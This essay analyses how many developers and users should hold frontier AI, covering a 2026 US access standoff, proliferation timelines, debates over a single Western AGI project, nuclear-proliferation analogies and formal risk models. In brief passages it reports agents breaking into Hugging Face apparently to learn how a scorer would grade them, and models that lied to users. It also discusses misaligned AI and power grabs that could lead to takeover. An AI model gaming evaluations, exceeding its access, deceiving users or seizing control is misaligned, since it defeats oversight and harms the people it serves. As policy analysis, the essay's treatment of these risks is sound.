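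The government partly reversed the order on 26 June, when it let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Engadget cites Semafor's figure of more than 100 institutions, including major corporations and government agencies. On 30 June the government lifted the export controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad.

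A government can therefore change the number of holders overnight if one company runs the model on its own computers. But this order took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it for defence, and it may have done little about the problem that prompted it. Anthropic found in tests that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, although government testers agreed that Fable's safeguards were very strong. The tests also don't address the reported worry about Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards to get past.

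The choice of holders was also controversial. The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* quotes John Coleman, a lawyer at a free speech organisation, who complained that nobody knew how the government had picked the companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

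The selection also affects protection against power grabs. An American president has the least control over foreign holders, and the June approval left them out. The remaining hundred or so holders were therefore less independent of the government than a mixed group of the same size would have been. But even foreign partners would have offered limited protection, because they all used a service that the government had just shown it could get switched off.

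### How the number grows without permission

Other companies can build the same capability. Anthropic predicted in June that many of them would have models comparable to Mythos within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI and Google had both restricted models with strong hacking abilities by the end of September, less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This is only indirect evidence that they had caught up, because a company might restrict a weaker model out of caution or for publicity. According to the Business Standard column, the June order was excellent marketing for Anthropic.

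In May 2026 Epoch AI put open-weight models about four months behind the best models. In July Britain's AI Security Institute put two leading Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's figure is for general ability, so a particular dangerous skill could take more or less time to spread. The Institute did assess a dangerous skill, but only in two models. Neither figure measures how long it takes before a criminal can run such a model cheaply and use it well.

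If the same lags applied to Mythos Preview, counting from its announcement in April, other developers would match it between August and November 2026. This projection may be too early, because a model that is unusually far ahead may take longer to match.

Training a model to a fixed level of capability also gets cheaper each year, even as reaching the frontier gets more expensive, as Helen Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. As an illustration, suppose a model able to help a novice attack a power grid costs $1 billion to train today, and that the cost falls by two-thirds each year. It would cost about $111 million after two years, $12 million after four and $1.4 million after six. Over that time, the number of companies that could afford to train it would grow from a handful to thousands.

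Toner compares this with nuclear weapons. Governments can track enriched uranium because a bomb needs a lot of it. If the amount needed kept falling, they would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium. She argues that AI is more like this imaginary case, since a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. A regime that tried to stop the spread would have to become more invasive each year and would still become less effective.

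Theft and imitation can shorten the wait further. A thief who copies a model's weights needs no training run. An imitator can use distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. Anthropic released Fable 5 with a filter to detect large-scale distillation. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Anthropic also secretly made the model less useful to anyone who seemed to be building a competing frontier system. Filters that block hacking requests should make distillation less dangerous, because an imitator can't copy answers that Fable never gives. But the imitator could still copy general programming skill, which is much of what a hacker needs.

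Governments could slow the spread of access through some of these routes. According to the Business Standard column, China's Ministry of Commerce has met technology companies to discuss restricting exports of their best models. If China restricted these exports, fewer strong open-weight models might appear, but nobody could recall the ones already published.

### The adaptation buffer

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already called for more work on preparing society, as a complement to limiting what AI systems can do, and described resilience as the capacity to adapt. Toner adds the idea that policy can lengthen this period and make use of it.

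Many of the preparations don't involve AI. For cybersecurity, Toner suggests teaching operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks they are likely to face, adding new capabilities to widely used defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring for outbreaks, and developing vaccines that work against many viruses. She presents these as examples, since she is not a specialist in either field.

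There are two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay wide release, which Toner supports as long as the delay is limited. Researchers can also predict a dangerous capability sooner, so that preparations start before it exists. Toner thought this had already happened in biology, because tests by AI companies suggested that models would soon help novices create known pathogens.

Developers now describe their restricted releases in similar terms. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* promises trusted defenders a "vital adaptation window". Anthropic's partners used their window to find more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June. Anthropic reported that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as an older model had helped it find two versions earlier. But Anthropic also said that checking,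 reporting and repairing flaws had become the bottleneck.

The value of extra time depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws. If they fix half of the remaining flaws every h months, the share still open after a buffer of L months is 2^(−L/h). The table uses the shortest and longest measured lags.

| Time to fix half the flaws | Still open after 4 months | Still open after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
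| 2 months | 25% | 9% |
| 6 months | 63% | 45% |
| 24 months | 89% | 82% |

This is an original illustration, not Toner's. A browser that updates itself might resemble the first row, while power station machinery, which engineers can seldom switch off, might resemble the last. Three more months of restriction would help the browser a lot but would barely help the power station. For systems that are slow to fix, faster repair or a plan for keeping them running during an attack may be worth more than a longer restriction.

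Defenders also have to repeat the work for each new model. A Mozilla engineer told Help Net Security that every round of repairs to Firefox had left fewer and subtler flaws, but Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures. Repairs made with Mythos Preview protect Firefox against attackers who later get a similar model, but a better model may find flaws that Mythos Preview missed.

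A small group of holders can't do all of this work. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber capabilities. It added about 150 organisations in the eight weeks after the April launch, and at that pace it would take about a century to reach 100,000. Open applications are faster, and so is letting people use the model for only one purpose. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how companies on its Enterprise plan can scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive suggested repairs, which gives them much of the defensive benefit without open-ended use of the model.

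Toner doesn't claim the buffer will be long enough. Several new threats might arrive together, or the necessary changes might be too hard to make in time. Somebody might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving almost no time to prepare. She also doubts that adaptation would work as well against AI systems that escape human control, because people have little experience of machines more capable than themselves.

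### What restriction can control

Restricting access to a given capability mostly delays wider access rather than preventing it. Developers have often widened access before their rivals would have forced them to. Anthropic released Fable 5 nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, and Google opened Argon to paying customers after two weeks. Neither company published the weights, but the releases suggest that commercial pressure can lead a developer to end a restriction well before a competitor catches up.

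Leicht thinks a determined government could do more than delay the spread of access. AI depends on chips and large data centres, which are easier to control than the encryption software that governments failed to restrict. A government with the most advanced AI could also use it to monitor imitators and extend its lead. According to the Business Standard column, even a more modest policy requires the American government to assume that companies will comply, that the technology won't leak and that nobody will reproduce it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* calls such policies brittle because they rely on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. A permanent lockdown may be possible, but it would require one government to control everyone else's access, which is dangerous if that government's leader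 attempts a power grab.

Restrictions have more effect on how many actors are at the frontier itself. Toner thinks export controls can't stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement, but could limit how many actors can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. So a few companies could remain the only ones able to train the newest models, even as older capabilities spread to everyone.

That spread would do little to prevent a power grab, which depends on the gap between the plotter's capabilities and everyone else's. To counter one, a legislature seven months behind would need access to the current model while the leading company still had its advantage, and someone would have to decide to provide it.

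## Should there be one frontier developer, a few or many?

Nobody decided that three companies should train frontier models, and the American government could change the number by merging them, closing all but one or funding new ones. Davidson and Hadshar's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024) examines the most drastic change, a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. Only one organisation in the West, in practice the United States, would train new frontier models, though other companies might still adapt and sell them. Several developers working under strict common rules would not count as one project, because no single organisation would control the technology.

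### What a merger would change

Developers that fear being overtaken have a reason to cut safety work short. A merged project would have no American rival, but Davidson and Hadshar doubt that this would help as much as it seems. Teams within the project could still race each other, and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition can also improve safety, because rivals look for faults in each other's models, publish safety research to appear responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference.

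The effect of a merger on the race with China is harder to predict. A country with a large lead can slow down when its systems become dangerous and still stay ahead, so pooling American computing power might reduce racing if it widened the American lead. But China might respond by pooling its own resources. Bureaucracy and a lack of competing ideas could also slow the American project. And if the government had justified the merger as a way to beat China, it might find a pause politically difficult even with a large lead.

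A single project would have fewer systems for thieves to break into and could expect the government's best protection. It would also be a more tempting target, and serious attacks might begin before its defences were ready. It might also have more staff than the laboratories it replaced. In an online discussion of the analysis, Hadshar imagined a national project with 1,000 employees, any of whom could be a spy, replacing three laboratories with 100 each.

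Davidson and Hadshar are more confident that a merger would concentrate power, though not about how much. The merged project would have no competitors, who are the people best able to expose its wrongdoing. It would also face less commercial pressure to sell its newest model, so the gap between its capabilities and everyone else's could grow. It would probably work more closely with the government, because the president and other officials can supervise one organisation more closely than five. That might improve security, but it would make the project and the government less independent of each other.

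A well-designed project could reduce these dangers. Many companies could compete to sell access to its models, and the law could bar it from political lobbying or investing in the media. But Davidson and Hadshar found no plan that seemed nearly strong enough, and asked what would stop the project from ignoring such limits once it was very powerful. A government could also reverse these policies.

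They concluded that it is very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad, but tentatively guessed that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. They also thought that how well projects are run matters more than how many there are. Whether a monopoly is safer than five companies could therefore depend on how accountable the monopoly is and how well the companies are regulated.

Their guess against a merger relies on a comparison they hadn't modelled. They put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, below 10%, which they said was lower than many people's estimates. Someone who puts it at 50% might accept more concentration of power for even a modest improvement in safety. Hadshar replied to one reader that a higher estimate wouldn't settle the question, because a merger could intensify the race with China and so make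 misalignment more likely. That is right, but the answer then depends on how China would react, and neither side of the debate has good evidence about that.

Some people favour a merger because they think it will happen anyway and would be better done early. They expect it partly because training keeps getting more expensive. Davidson and Hadshar answer that rising costs lead to few developers, though not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, a second company can enter, take half the revenue and still cover its costs. Supporters of a merger also expect a government to want control for national security, but contracts and partnerships can provide much of that control without reducing the number of companies. Leicht thinks American developers are already close to such a partnership.

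### More gambles or more chances of success?

One critic in the discussion compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls are safe systems and others are misaligned. More projects mean more draws. If one bad draw is enough for a catastrophe, and a good draw does little to prevent it, the world should draw as rarely as possible and inspect each ball before drawing again.

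The critic noted that this resembles the unilateralist's curse but has a different cause. The curse arises because people disagree about an initiative, whereas the urn would be dangerous even if every developer had the same opinions. The arithmetic is the same as for misuse. If each project has an independent 5% chance of building a catastrophic system, the total risk is 5% with one project, 14% with three and 26% with six.

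Hadshar replied that more projects also mean more attempts at making AI safe. Davidson went further, arguing that one responsible developer could change what all the others do. It might find and share a reliable way to align AI systems. It might produce convincing experimental evidence that ordinary training makes AI seek power, which would lead other developers and regulators to take the problem seriously. Or it might show that a company can develop AGI safely and still make money, which would leave its rivals no excuse for not doing the same.

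A simple calculation shows how good the developers have to be for this reply to work. Suppose again that each project has a 5% chance of catastrophe, but that each also has some chance of first finding a method that removes the danger completely, and that whoever finds it shares it with everybody at once. (These numbers are an original illustration, not taken from the discussion.)

| Number of projects | No method to find | Each has a 20% chance of finding it | Each has a 60% chance of finding it |
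|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 6.2% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 14.3% | 7.3% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 26.5% | 6.9% | 0.1% |

A second project lowers the risk only if each project has a better than even chance of finding the method, and even then the reduction depends on the discoverer sharing it. If each project has a 60% chance of finding the method and discoverers keep it to themselves half the time, the total risk is 2.8% with two projects, compared with 2.0% with one.

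The critic doubted that companies would share a method for aligning AI, because it would be valuable intellectual property and, by the critic's account, developers had shared little safety research that was useful in products. The critic also roughly estimated the chance that each of Davidson's three achievements, if it happened, would meaningfully change the risk of catastrophe: 75% for a shared alignment method, 30% for the experimental evidence and 20% for good commercial practices. Davidson expected the evidence to matter far more than the critic did. He said in 2024 that there was practically no evidence that AI seeks power by default, so a clear demonstration could change attitudes everywhere.

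The events of July 2026 support each of them a little. Anthropic searched its own test records after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, so one developer's openness changed what another did. But admitting to an accident doesn't give competitors a technique they can use. The agents also weren't clearly seeking power, since their main aim seems to have been to learn how a scorer would mark them.

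The two also disagreed about what happens if only some developers solve alignment. Davidson suggested that five projects, two of which had solved it, would be safer than a single project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The single project would avoid disaster 40% of the time, so the five are safer only if the two safe projects can persuade or contain the other three more often than that. The critic expected this to be difficult because attack seems easier than defence. People are easy to kill, an AI system could gain control by threatening a few of them, and engineered diseases may spread faster than anyone can develop a cure. Hadshar was more worried about a misaligned system with no equals than about one surrounded by powerful systems that work as intended.

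Hadshar's view is more plausible if a misaligned system would mostly attack software, and the critic's view is more plausible if it could design a pandemic. Davidson accepted something like this. He thought the benefits of one good developer outweighed the dangers of one bad one for the next few years, but that the balance could easily reverse once AI was able to design world-ending weapons. On that view, the best number of developers falls over time, but they would then need to merge when the merged project would be most able to seize power.

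The urn argument also assumes that a single project would draw less often. But a developer draws each time it trains a new kind of system, so one project with the combined budget of three companies could train as many systems as they did. To reduce the risk, it would have to train fewer or inspect them more carefully. Another reader thought that a central project could more easily stop and investigate a worrying result, since no American competitor could overtake it in the meantime. But a project created to beat China might be just as rushed.

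The critic and Davidson returned to the argument after several companies released models that blatantly lied to users. The critic took this as evidence that customers will put up with a misaligned model if it is capable enough, and admitted to using such models. Davidson agreed, but changed his mind only slightly because he didn't think a government project would do much better by default. Other conversations had also made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but that two were probably better than six.

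### How many developers could a government protect?

The critic made a similar argument about theft. Suppose a hostile state has a 50% chance of stealing the model from a single central project. With three projects, the state has to divide its efforts, so its chance of stealing from each might fall to 33%, but its chance of stealing from at least one would be 70%. For three projects to be as safe as one, the chance for each would have to fall to about 21%.

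Hadshar replied that each project's security should be judged by whether it is good enough. She agreed that one project would probably be more secure than several, but she expected that the American government could protect two to five projects at the fourth level of a five-level security scale, and perhaps at the fifth. The top two levels are for defence against the most capable states. If this reduced the chance of theft to 2% per project, the chance of at least one theft among three projects would be about 6%. The two extra projects would add 4 percentage points of risk, compared with 20 in the critic's example, so a much smaller benefit would justify them.

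The answer therefore depends on whether the government can do what Hadshar expects. She gave no detailed grounds for the range of two to five, and the analysis says that its authors aren't security experts. OpenAI took a week to notice the peak of its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that at least one leading developer was far from this level of security in 2026. But such failures might lead the government to impose the standards Hadshar had in mind.

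The discussion doesn't cover two drawbacks of common protection. If one agency secured all five projects in the same way, a single flaw could expose all of them. The agency would also have people inside every developer, which might be acceptable if the main danger is foreign theft, but would make the developers a weaker check on their own government.

Another reader questioned whether a central project would attract more thieves. A model of a given capability is worth the same to a thief whoever built it, so better protection should mean fewer thefts. Hadshar answered that if the United States put all its resources into one project, China might conclude that AGI mattered more than anything else and try much harder to steal it. Whether a merger increases theft may therefore depend on how a government presents it. A project set up to make AI safe might alarm China less than one set up to win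 a race, though Hadshar thought a project set up to win a race was much more likely.

### The case for restricting development

One reader thought Davidson and Hadshar had missed the most important consideration, that a single project would probably slow progress a great deal. The reader cited nuclear fusion research, which had many small projects in the 1960s. By this account, a faction then won most of the government funding for one very large machine, and progress nearly stopped for decades. Another reader thought fusion was more likely just hard until better magnets and electronics became available. Davidson agreed that slower progress could be a benefit, but didn't want to get it through bureaucracy, which would also delay safety work and make the project less competent.

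Barnett and Scher want the world to be able to stop frontier development deliberately. Each additional developer makes a coordinated halt harder, because a single developer that continues can make the halt fail. If each developer had an independent 90% chance of complying, the chance that all of them complied would be 73% with three developers and 35% with ten. But developers in one country don't decide independently when their government can order them to stop. One of Davidson and Hadshar's readers pointed out that the American government could pause several companies quite easily if it already supervised them closely. Extra American companies therefore make a halt less difficult than extra countries would, and merging the American companies would not stop a Chinese one.

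A single project shared by the United States and China would end the race between them. According to one reply in the discussion, the case for this is probably stronger than the case for merging American companies, since no government can regulate both countries. But a shared project would lose most of the security benefits, and each country might run a secret project alongside it. Hadshar thought the two countries were very unlikely to agree.

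A national project might also be dangerous because of how other countries would react. The policy paper *Superintelligence Strategy* warned that an American attempt to gain exclusive control of superintelligent AI could provoke fierce retaliation from China, perhaps through a cyberattack (Slashdot, *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'*). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, wrote it with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI. They compare the situation to nuclear deterrence. Any state that seems about to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, so none dares to try. Wang's company sold training data to AI developers, so he had a commercial interest in how many developers there were, though the argument doesn't rely on his judgement of the market.

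This argument counts against exclusive control, but it doesn't favour a large number of developers. A private company about to leave everyone else behind could provoke the same response as a national project. Sabotage is a more credible threat against a few large data centres than against hundreds of small ones, so very many developers would be harder to deter and to halt. The paper's reasoning best fits a small number of developers in more than one country, each able to see roughly what the others are doing. That reasoning would be much weaker if China could not detect an American lead in time, or was unwilling to risk war over it.

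### The case for wider access

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks and make biological weapons. But he objects that a handful of companies now decide who can work at the frontier and what research they may do there. He cites Anthropic, which secretly weakened its model for suspected competitors. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski argues that it had assumed the decision was its to make.

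He compares AI to the internet, which could have become a closed system run by telephone and computer companies. The engineers who designed its basic protocols kept them open, so anyone could build on them without asking permission, and whole industries grew from them. He also argues that openness makes technology safer, citing medicine and aviation, which improved when people could challenge assumptions and find mistakes.

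The comparison supports Konwinski's point about innovation better than his point about safety. An open protocol for connecting computers doesn't enable a novice to make a weapon. Aircraft engineers learned from crashes that each killed a limited number of people, and they could then correct the fault in other aircraft. Nobody can correct every copy of a model once its weights are published. His argument is most persuasive for finding hidden flaws, where more independent experts would help, and least persuasive for capabilities that do irreversible harm the first time somebody misuses them.

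Konwinski proposes a research commons in which scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale computing, access to the best models, and public and charitable money. He explicitly rejects "openness at all costs" and doesn't expect the commons to match the budgets of the largest companies. The commons would count as one more developer. The number of new holders would depend on whether it published the weights of a dangerous model or let approved researchers use it on shared machines, which the essay leaves open. Konwinski co-founded Databricks, which sells software for building AI systems, and the AI search company Perplexity. Both could benefit from wider access to frontier models, so he has an interest worth allowing for, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

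*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly objects that developers set the rules for access case by case. It proposes shared standards for who gets access, how and when. These could make the choice of holders fairer and easier to question without increasing their number.

Leicht calls one argument for wider access dishonest, though he says he would be tempted to make it himself. It holds that closed development is the real danger and open models are comparatively safe, because the worst incidents so far have come from OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's testers, which are among the most safety-conscious organisations in the field. These organisations cause the visible incidents because for now only they have models this capable. Careless developers and criminals will get similar models later, and filters like those that persuaded the government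 to allow Fable 5's release can't protect a model whose users can retrain it.

Leicht therefore expects governments to take control, and asks how they can do so without leaving intelligence agencies or political appointees in charge of everything. He proposes choosing security measures that also divide power between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the executive and the legislature, and between the government and outside organisations. The number of companies could stay small while several institutions shared authority over them.

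Some of these divisions would protect against a power grab much better than others. An intelligence agency and a civilian agency may catch each other's mistakes, but both usually answer to the same president. A legislature with its own experts or an outside organisation would be a more independent check, but it would need to see the newest models. A government that is restricting access to AI for security reasons will be reluctant to show them to people it doesn't control.

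Bostrom, who co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse, would spread ownership instead. In his model of open global investment, private companies develop AGI with government support, and people around the world can buy shares in them. He describes versions with one leading company and with several, and suggests resisting nationalisation because it would move the world further from this arrangement. Shareholders wouldn't have access to the model, so millions of people could benefit from AGI without adding to the number who could misuse it. But their lack of access would also make them slow to stop a chief executive who was using it to seize power. Open ownership might reduce other countries' resentment of an American lead, but it can't replace a rival or a regulator who can examine the model.

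### The positions compared

Only Davidson and Hadshar list ways they might be wrong. For the others, the last column gives the evidence that would most weaken their arguments.

| Position | Preferred number of developers | Danger it weighs most | Evidence that would change its view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic who used the urn | As few as possible, under central control | One misaligned system causes a catastrophe | Safe AI systems reliably contain misaligned ones, or developers freely share safety methods |
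| Davidson and Hadshar | More than one; Davidson thinks two probably better than one or six | Concentration of power | The government can't secure several projects, regulation can't slow their race, China wouldn't respond to a merger, or somebody designs a single project with strong safeguards |
| Barnett and Scher | Few enough for a coordinated halt | Human extinction through AI | Researchers learn to align very capable AI, or a halt proves impossible to enforce |
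| Schmidt, Wang and Hendrycks | No set number, but no American project with exclusive control | Sabotage or war between states | Rival states can't detect a bid for exclusive control or wouldn't retaliate |
| Konwinski | The existing companies and a large open research commons | A few private companies control the frontier | Openly shared research leads to a serious attack, or outside researchers find few flaws that the companies missed |
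| Leicht | No set number, but several institutions share control | Governments respond to real security threats by concentrating power | Divided oversight is too slow to stop attacks, or the institutions that share control all obey the executive |

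## Can an optimal number of holders be calculated?

Political scientists debated how many states should have nuclear weapons long before anyone asked how many companies should have frontier AI. Some thought a slow increase would make the world safer, others thought each new nuclear state made a disaster more likely, and a few tried to answer the question with formal models. Researchers later modeled a race between AI developers in which the number of teams can vary. None of this work weighs the risk of misuse against the risk of power grabs, but it shows what one would need to know to calculate an optimal number.

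### The nuclear debate

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz made the best-known argument for more nuclear states in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981). He argued that a gradual spread would be better than either a rapid one or none. He reasoned that states are less willing to go to war when the likely losses are large compared with the gains. An attacker who faces nuclear weapons can hope for only small gains, because a large one would invite retaliation. Leaders don't need to be clever to see this, since everyone knows how much damage a few warheads can do. Waltz expected small and poor states to feel the same constraints as the superpowers, and pointed out that earlier fears about a nuclear-armed China had proved unfounded.

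Waltz wanted nuclear weapons to spread slowly so that states would have time to get used to them. Seven states had acquired them in 35 years, and he thought there might one day be ten, twelve or eighteen. But he preferred to have only two great powers, because each would know exactly whom to watch, whereas with three or more, alliances shift and nobody can be sure who threatens whom or who will deal with a threat. Waltz didn't think new nuclear states would upset this arrangement, because a state needs far more than a few warheads to be a great power. He was therefore counting nuclear states and great powers separately, and a similar distinction applies in frontier AI between the number of developers that can train the best models and the number of organisations that can use them.

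Scott Sagan, another political scientist, replied that military organisations control nuclear weapons, rather than states as Waltz imagined, and that these organisations have fixed routines, narrow goals and internal rivalries. Sagan's *More Will Be Worse* argues that deterrence is stable only if no state attacks a rival that is still building its first weapons, each side's forces can survive a surprise attack, and nobody uses a weapon by accident or without authority. A perfectly rational state would meet all three conditions, but Sagan thought real armed forces often wouldn't.

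Much of his evidence comes from the United States, which he considered a hard test for his theory because American civilians have strong control over a professional military. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, the air force put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California, then launched the tenth over the Pacific in a previously scheduled test. Nobody responsible had considered how this might look to the Soviet Union. At a base in Montana, officers rigged their missiles so they could launch them without outside permission, and somebody later altered the evidence to hide this from investigators. On 28 October, air defence headquarters heard that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, because a radar operator had loaded a training tape that simulated an attack.

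Sagan also doubted that adding safeguards always helps. An extra backup makes a system more complicated and harder to understand, and it can introduce a hidden fault that disables several safeguards at once. This weakens the case for treating additional AI holders as backups for one another.

Waltz and Sagan set out their positions side by side in a book, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, and Cimbala (2017) still considered the split between the two camps the important one in the field. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009), a blog post, called their debate a "completely unfair fight" because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. The same asymmetry makes misuse more likely as the number of AI holders grows. But the comparison also has to include the ruinous arms races and conventional wars that Waltz thought some countries would face without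 nuclear weapons. Keeping the number of AI holders low likewise prevents some disasters while making others more likely.

### What the formal models found

In *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982) turned part of Waltz's argument into a model. They assumed that a conflict between a nuclear state and a non-nuclear one may become nuclear, but that fear of retaliation makes this unlikely between two nuclear states. In their model, the chance of a conflict becoming nuclear therefore rises with the number of nuclear states and then falls, reaching zero once every state has nuclear weapons.

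A simple count shows why. Suppose there are ten countries, which form 45 pairs, and any two are equally likely to come into conflict. (This example is not theirs.) If one country has nuclear weapons, 9 of the pairs are unequal, meaning that only one country in the pair has them. If five countries have them, 25 pairs are unequal. The number falls back to 9 if nine countries have them, and to zero if all ten do.

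When holders are weak at blocking one another, the danger of a power grab also rises and then falls as their number grows. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker concluded that unequal access to nuclear weapons might be more dangerous than their spread, much as Forethought and Cotra worry most about a gap in AI capabilities. A government that accepted this reasoning but stopped expanding access halfway would leave the number of holders where the danger is greatest.

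The risk falls to zero only if deterrence between nuclear states is perfect. Suppose that 10% of conflicts between a nuclear and a non-nuclear state become nuclear. With one nuclear state among the ten, the average risk per conflict is 2%. If all ten are nuclear, the average is the risk in a conflict between two nuclear states, so arming everyone is safer than arming one only if that risk is below 2%. Deterrence may also restrain a government that knows its rival will retaliate, but it would not restrain a cult that wants the world to end or prevent a false alarm caused by a radar operator loading the wrong tape.

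Intriligator and Brito (1981) had addressed the same question a year earlier in *Nuclear proliferation and the probability of nuclear war*. In *Proliferation and the Probability of War*, Brito and Intriligator (1996) were sceptical that models could answer it at all. They argued that a model would have to estimate how much each state's likelihood of starting a nuclear war changes as others acquire the weapons, not just whether it rises or falls, and that most models in economics and political science can't do this.

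Suppose four nuclear states become five, and deterrence makes each of them less likely to start a war. The total risk falls only if each becomes more than 20% less likely to do so. With a 15% reduction, the total rises even though every state is more cautious. Waltz could therefore be right that nuclear weapons make states more cautious, and adding nuclear states could still make war more likely. Brito and Intriligator added that accidents and other unintended behaviour were probably a greater danger than deliberate war, which puts them closer to Sagan.

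### A race between AI developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works as intended.

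A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, differences in capability mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same level of safety, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster if it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/*n*. No team wants to change its choice when the two are equal, and that happens at:

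s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as *en*, every team takes full precautions. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), which rises with each additional team.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two and five teams with moderate enmity (*e* = 0.5).

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
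|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

In this model, more teams make a disaster more likely except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. Five teams are then safer than two, because only weak teams take risks and the winner of five is less likely to be weak. Knowing more about rivals also raises the risk, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. AI developers today probably fall between the last two rows, since they publish benchmark scores for the models they release but disclose little about the ones they are still training.

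In the model, a single team has nobody to beat, so it takes full precautions and the risk is zero. That makes one the best number, but only because the model leaves out what a team does after it succeeds. A team that builds a safe AI and uses it to take over the country counts as a success. The model also assumes that a single team has no other reason to hurry, such as investors or an election. It supports the claim that racing can make each developer less careful more strongly than the claim that a monopoly is safe.

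More recent work doesn't fill this gap. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. They find that pausing can be in both states' interest if losing control of the AI would be much worse than losing the race. They fix the number of players at two because computing power and talent are concentrated, so their model can't be used to test whether three would be better.

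In their model, Roussel and colleagues give racing a 15% chance of catastrophe, which they describe as an evidence-based estimate. In the surveys they cite, the median estimate for human extinction is about 5%, the average for bad or extremely bad outcomes is 31%, and between 38% and 51% of researchers see at least a 10% chance of disaster. A figure of 15% is a reasonable choice from that range, but so are 8% and 25%. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that the surveys are very uncertain. That uncertainty matters less for their main argument, that a pause can be rational under some conditions, than it would for calculating an exact number of developers.

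### A model with both dangers

The following model is an original illustration, and none of the researchers above proposed it. It adds the expected loss from misuse to the expected loss from a power grab:

L(n) = M[1 − (1 − p)^n] + C · n · a · (1 − b)^(n − 1)

Here *M* is the loss if misuse causes a catastrophe, and *C* is the loss if a power grab succeeds. The formula multiplies each loss by the corresponding risk calculated earlier. As before, *p* is each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe through misuse, *a* is its chance of attempting a power grab, and *b* is the chance that any given other holder blocks the attempt. All the probabilities cover the same period. The best number of holders is the *n* that makes L(n) smallest.

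Suppose, for illustration only, that the two catastrophes are equally bad, so that *M* and *C* are both 1, and that *a* is 5%, *b* is 0.6 and *p* is 1%.

| Number of holders | Loss from misuse | Loss from power grabs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 | 0.0600 |
| 2 | 0.0199 | 0.0400 | 0.0599 |
| 3 | 0.0297 | 0.0240 | 0.0537 |
| 4 | 0.0394 | 0.0128 | 0.0522 |
| 5 | 0.0490 | 0.0064 | 0.0554 |

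The best number is four. A second holder makes almost no difference, because it adds 0.0099 to the loss from misuse and removes 0.0100 from the loss from power grabs. The third and fourth holders remove more than they add. A fifth adds 0.0096 to the loss from misuse but removes only 0.0064 from the loss from power grabs, because power grabs are already very unlikely to succeed with four holders.

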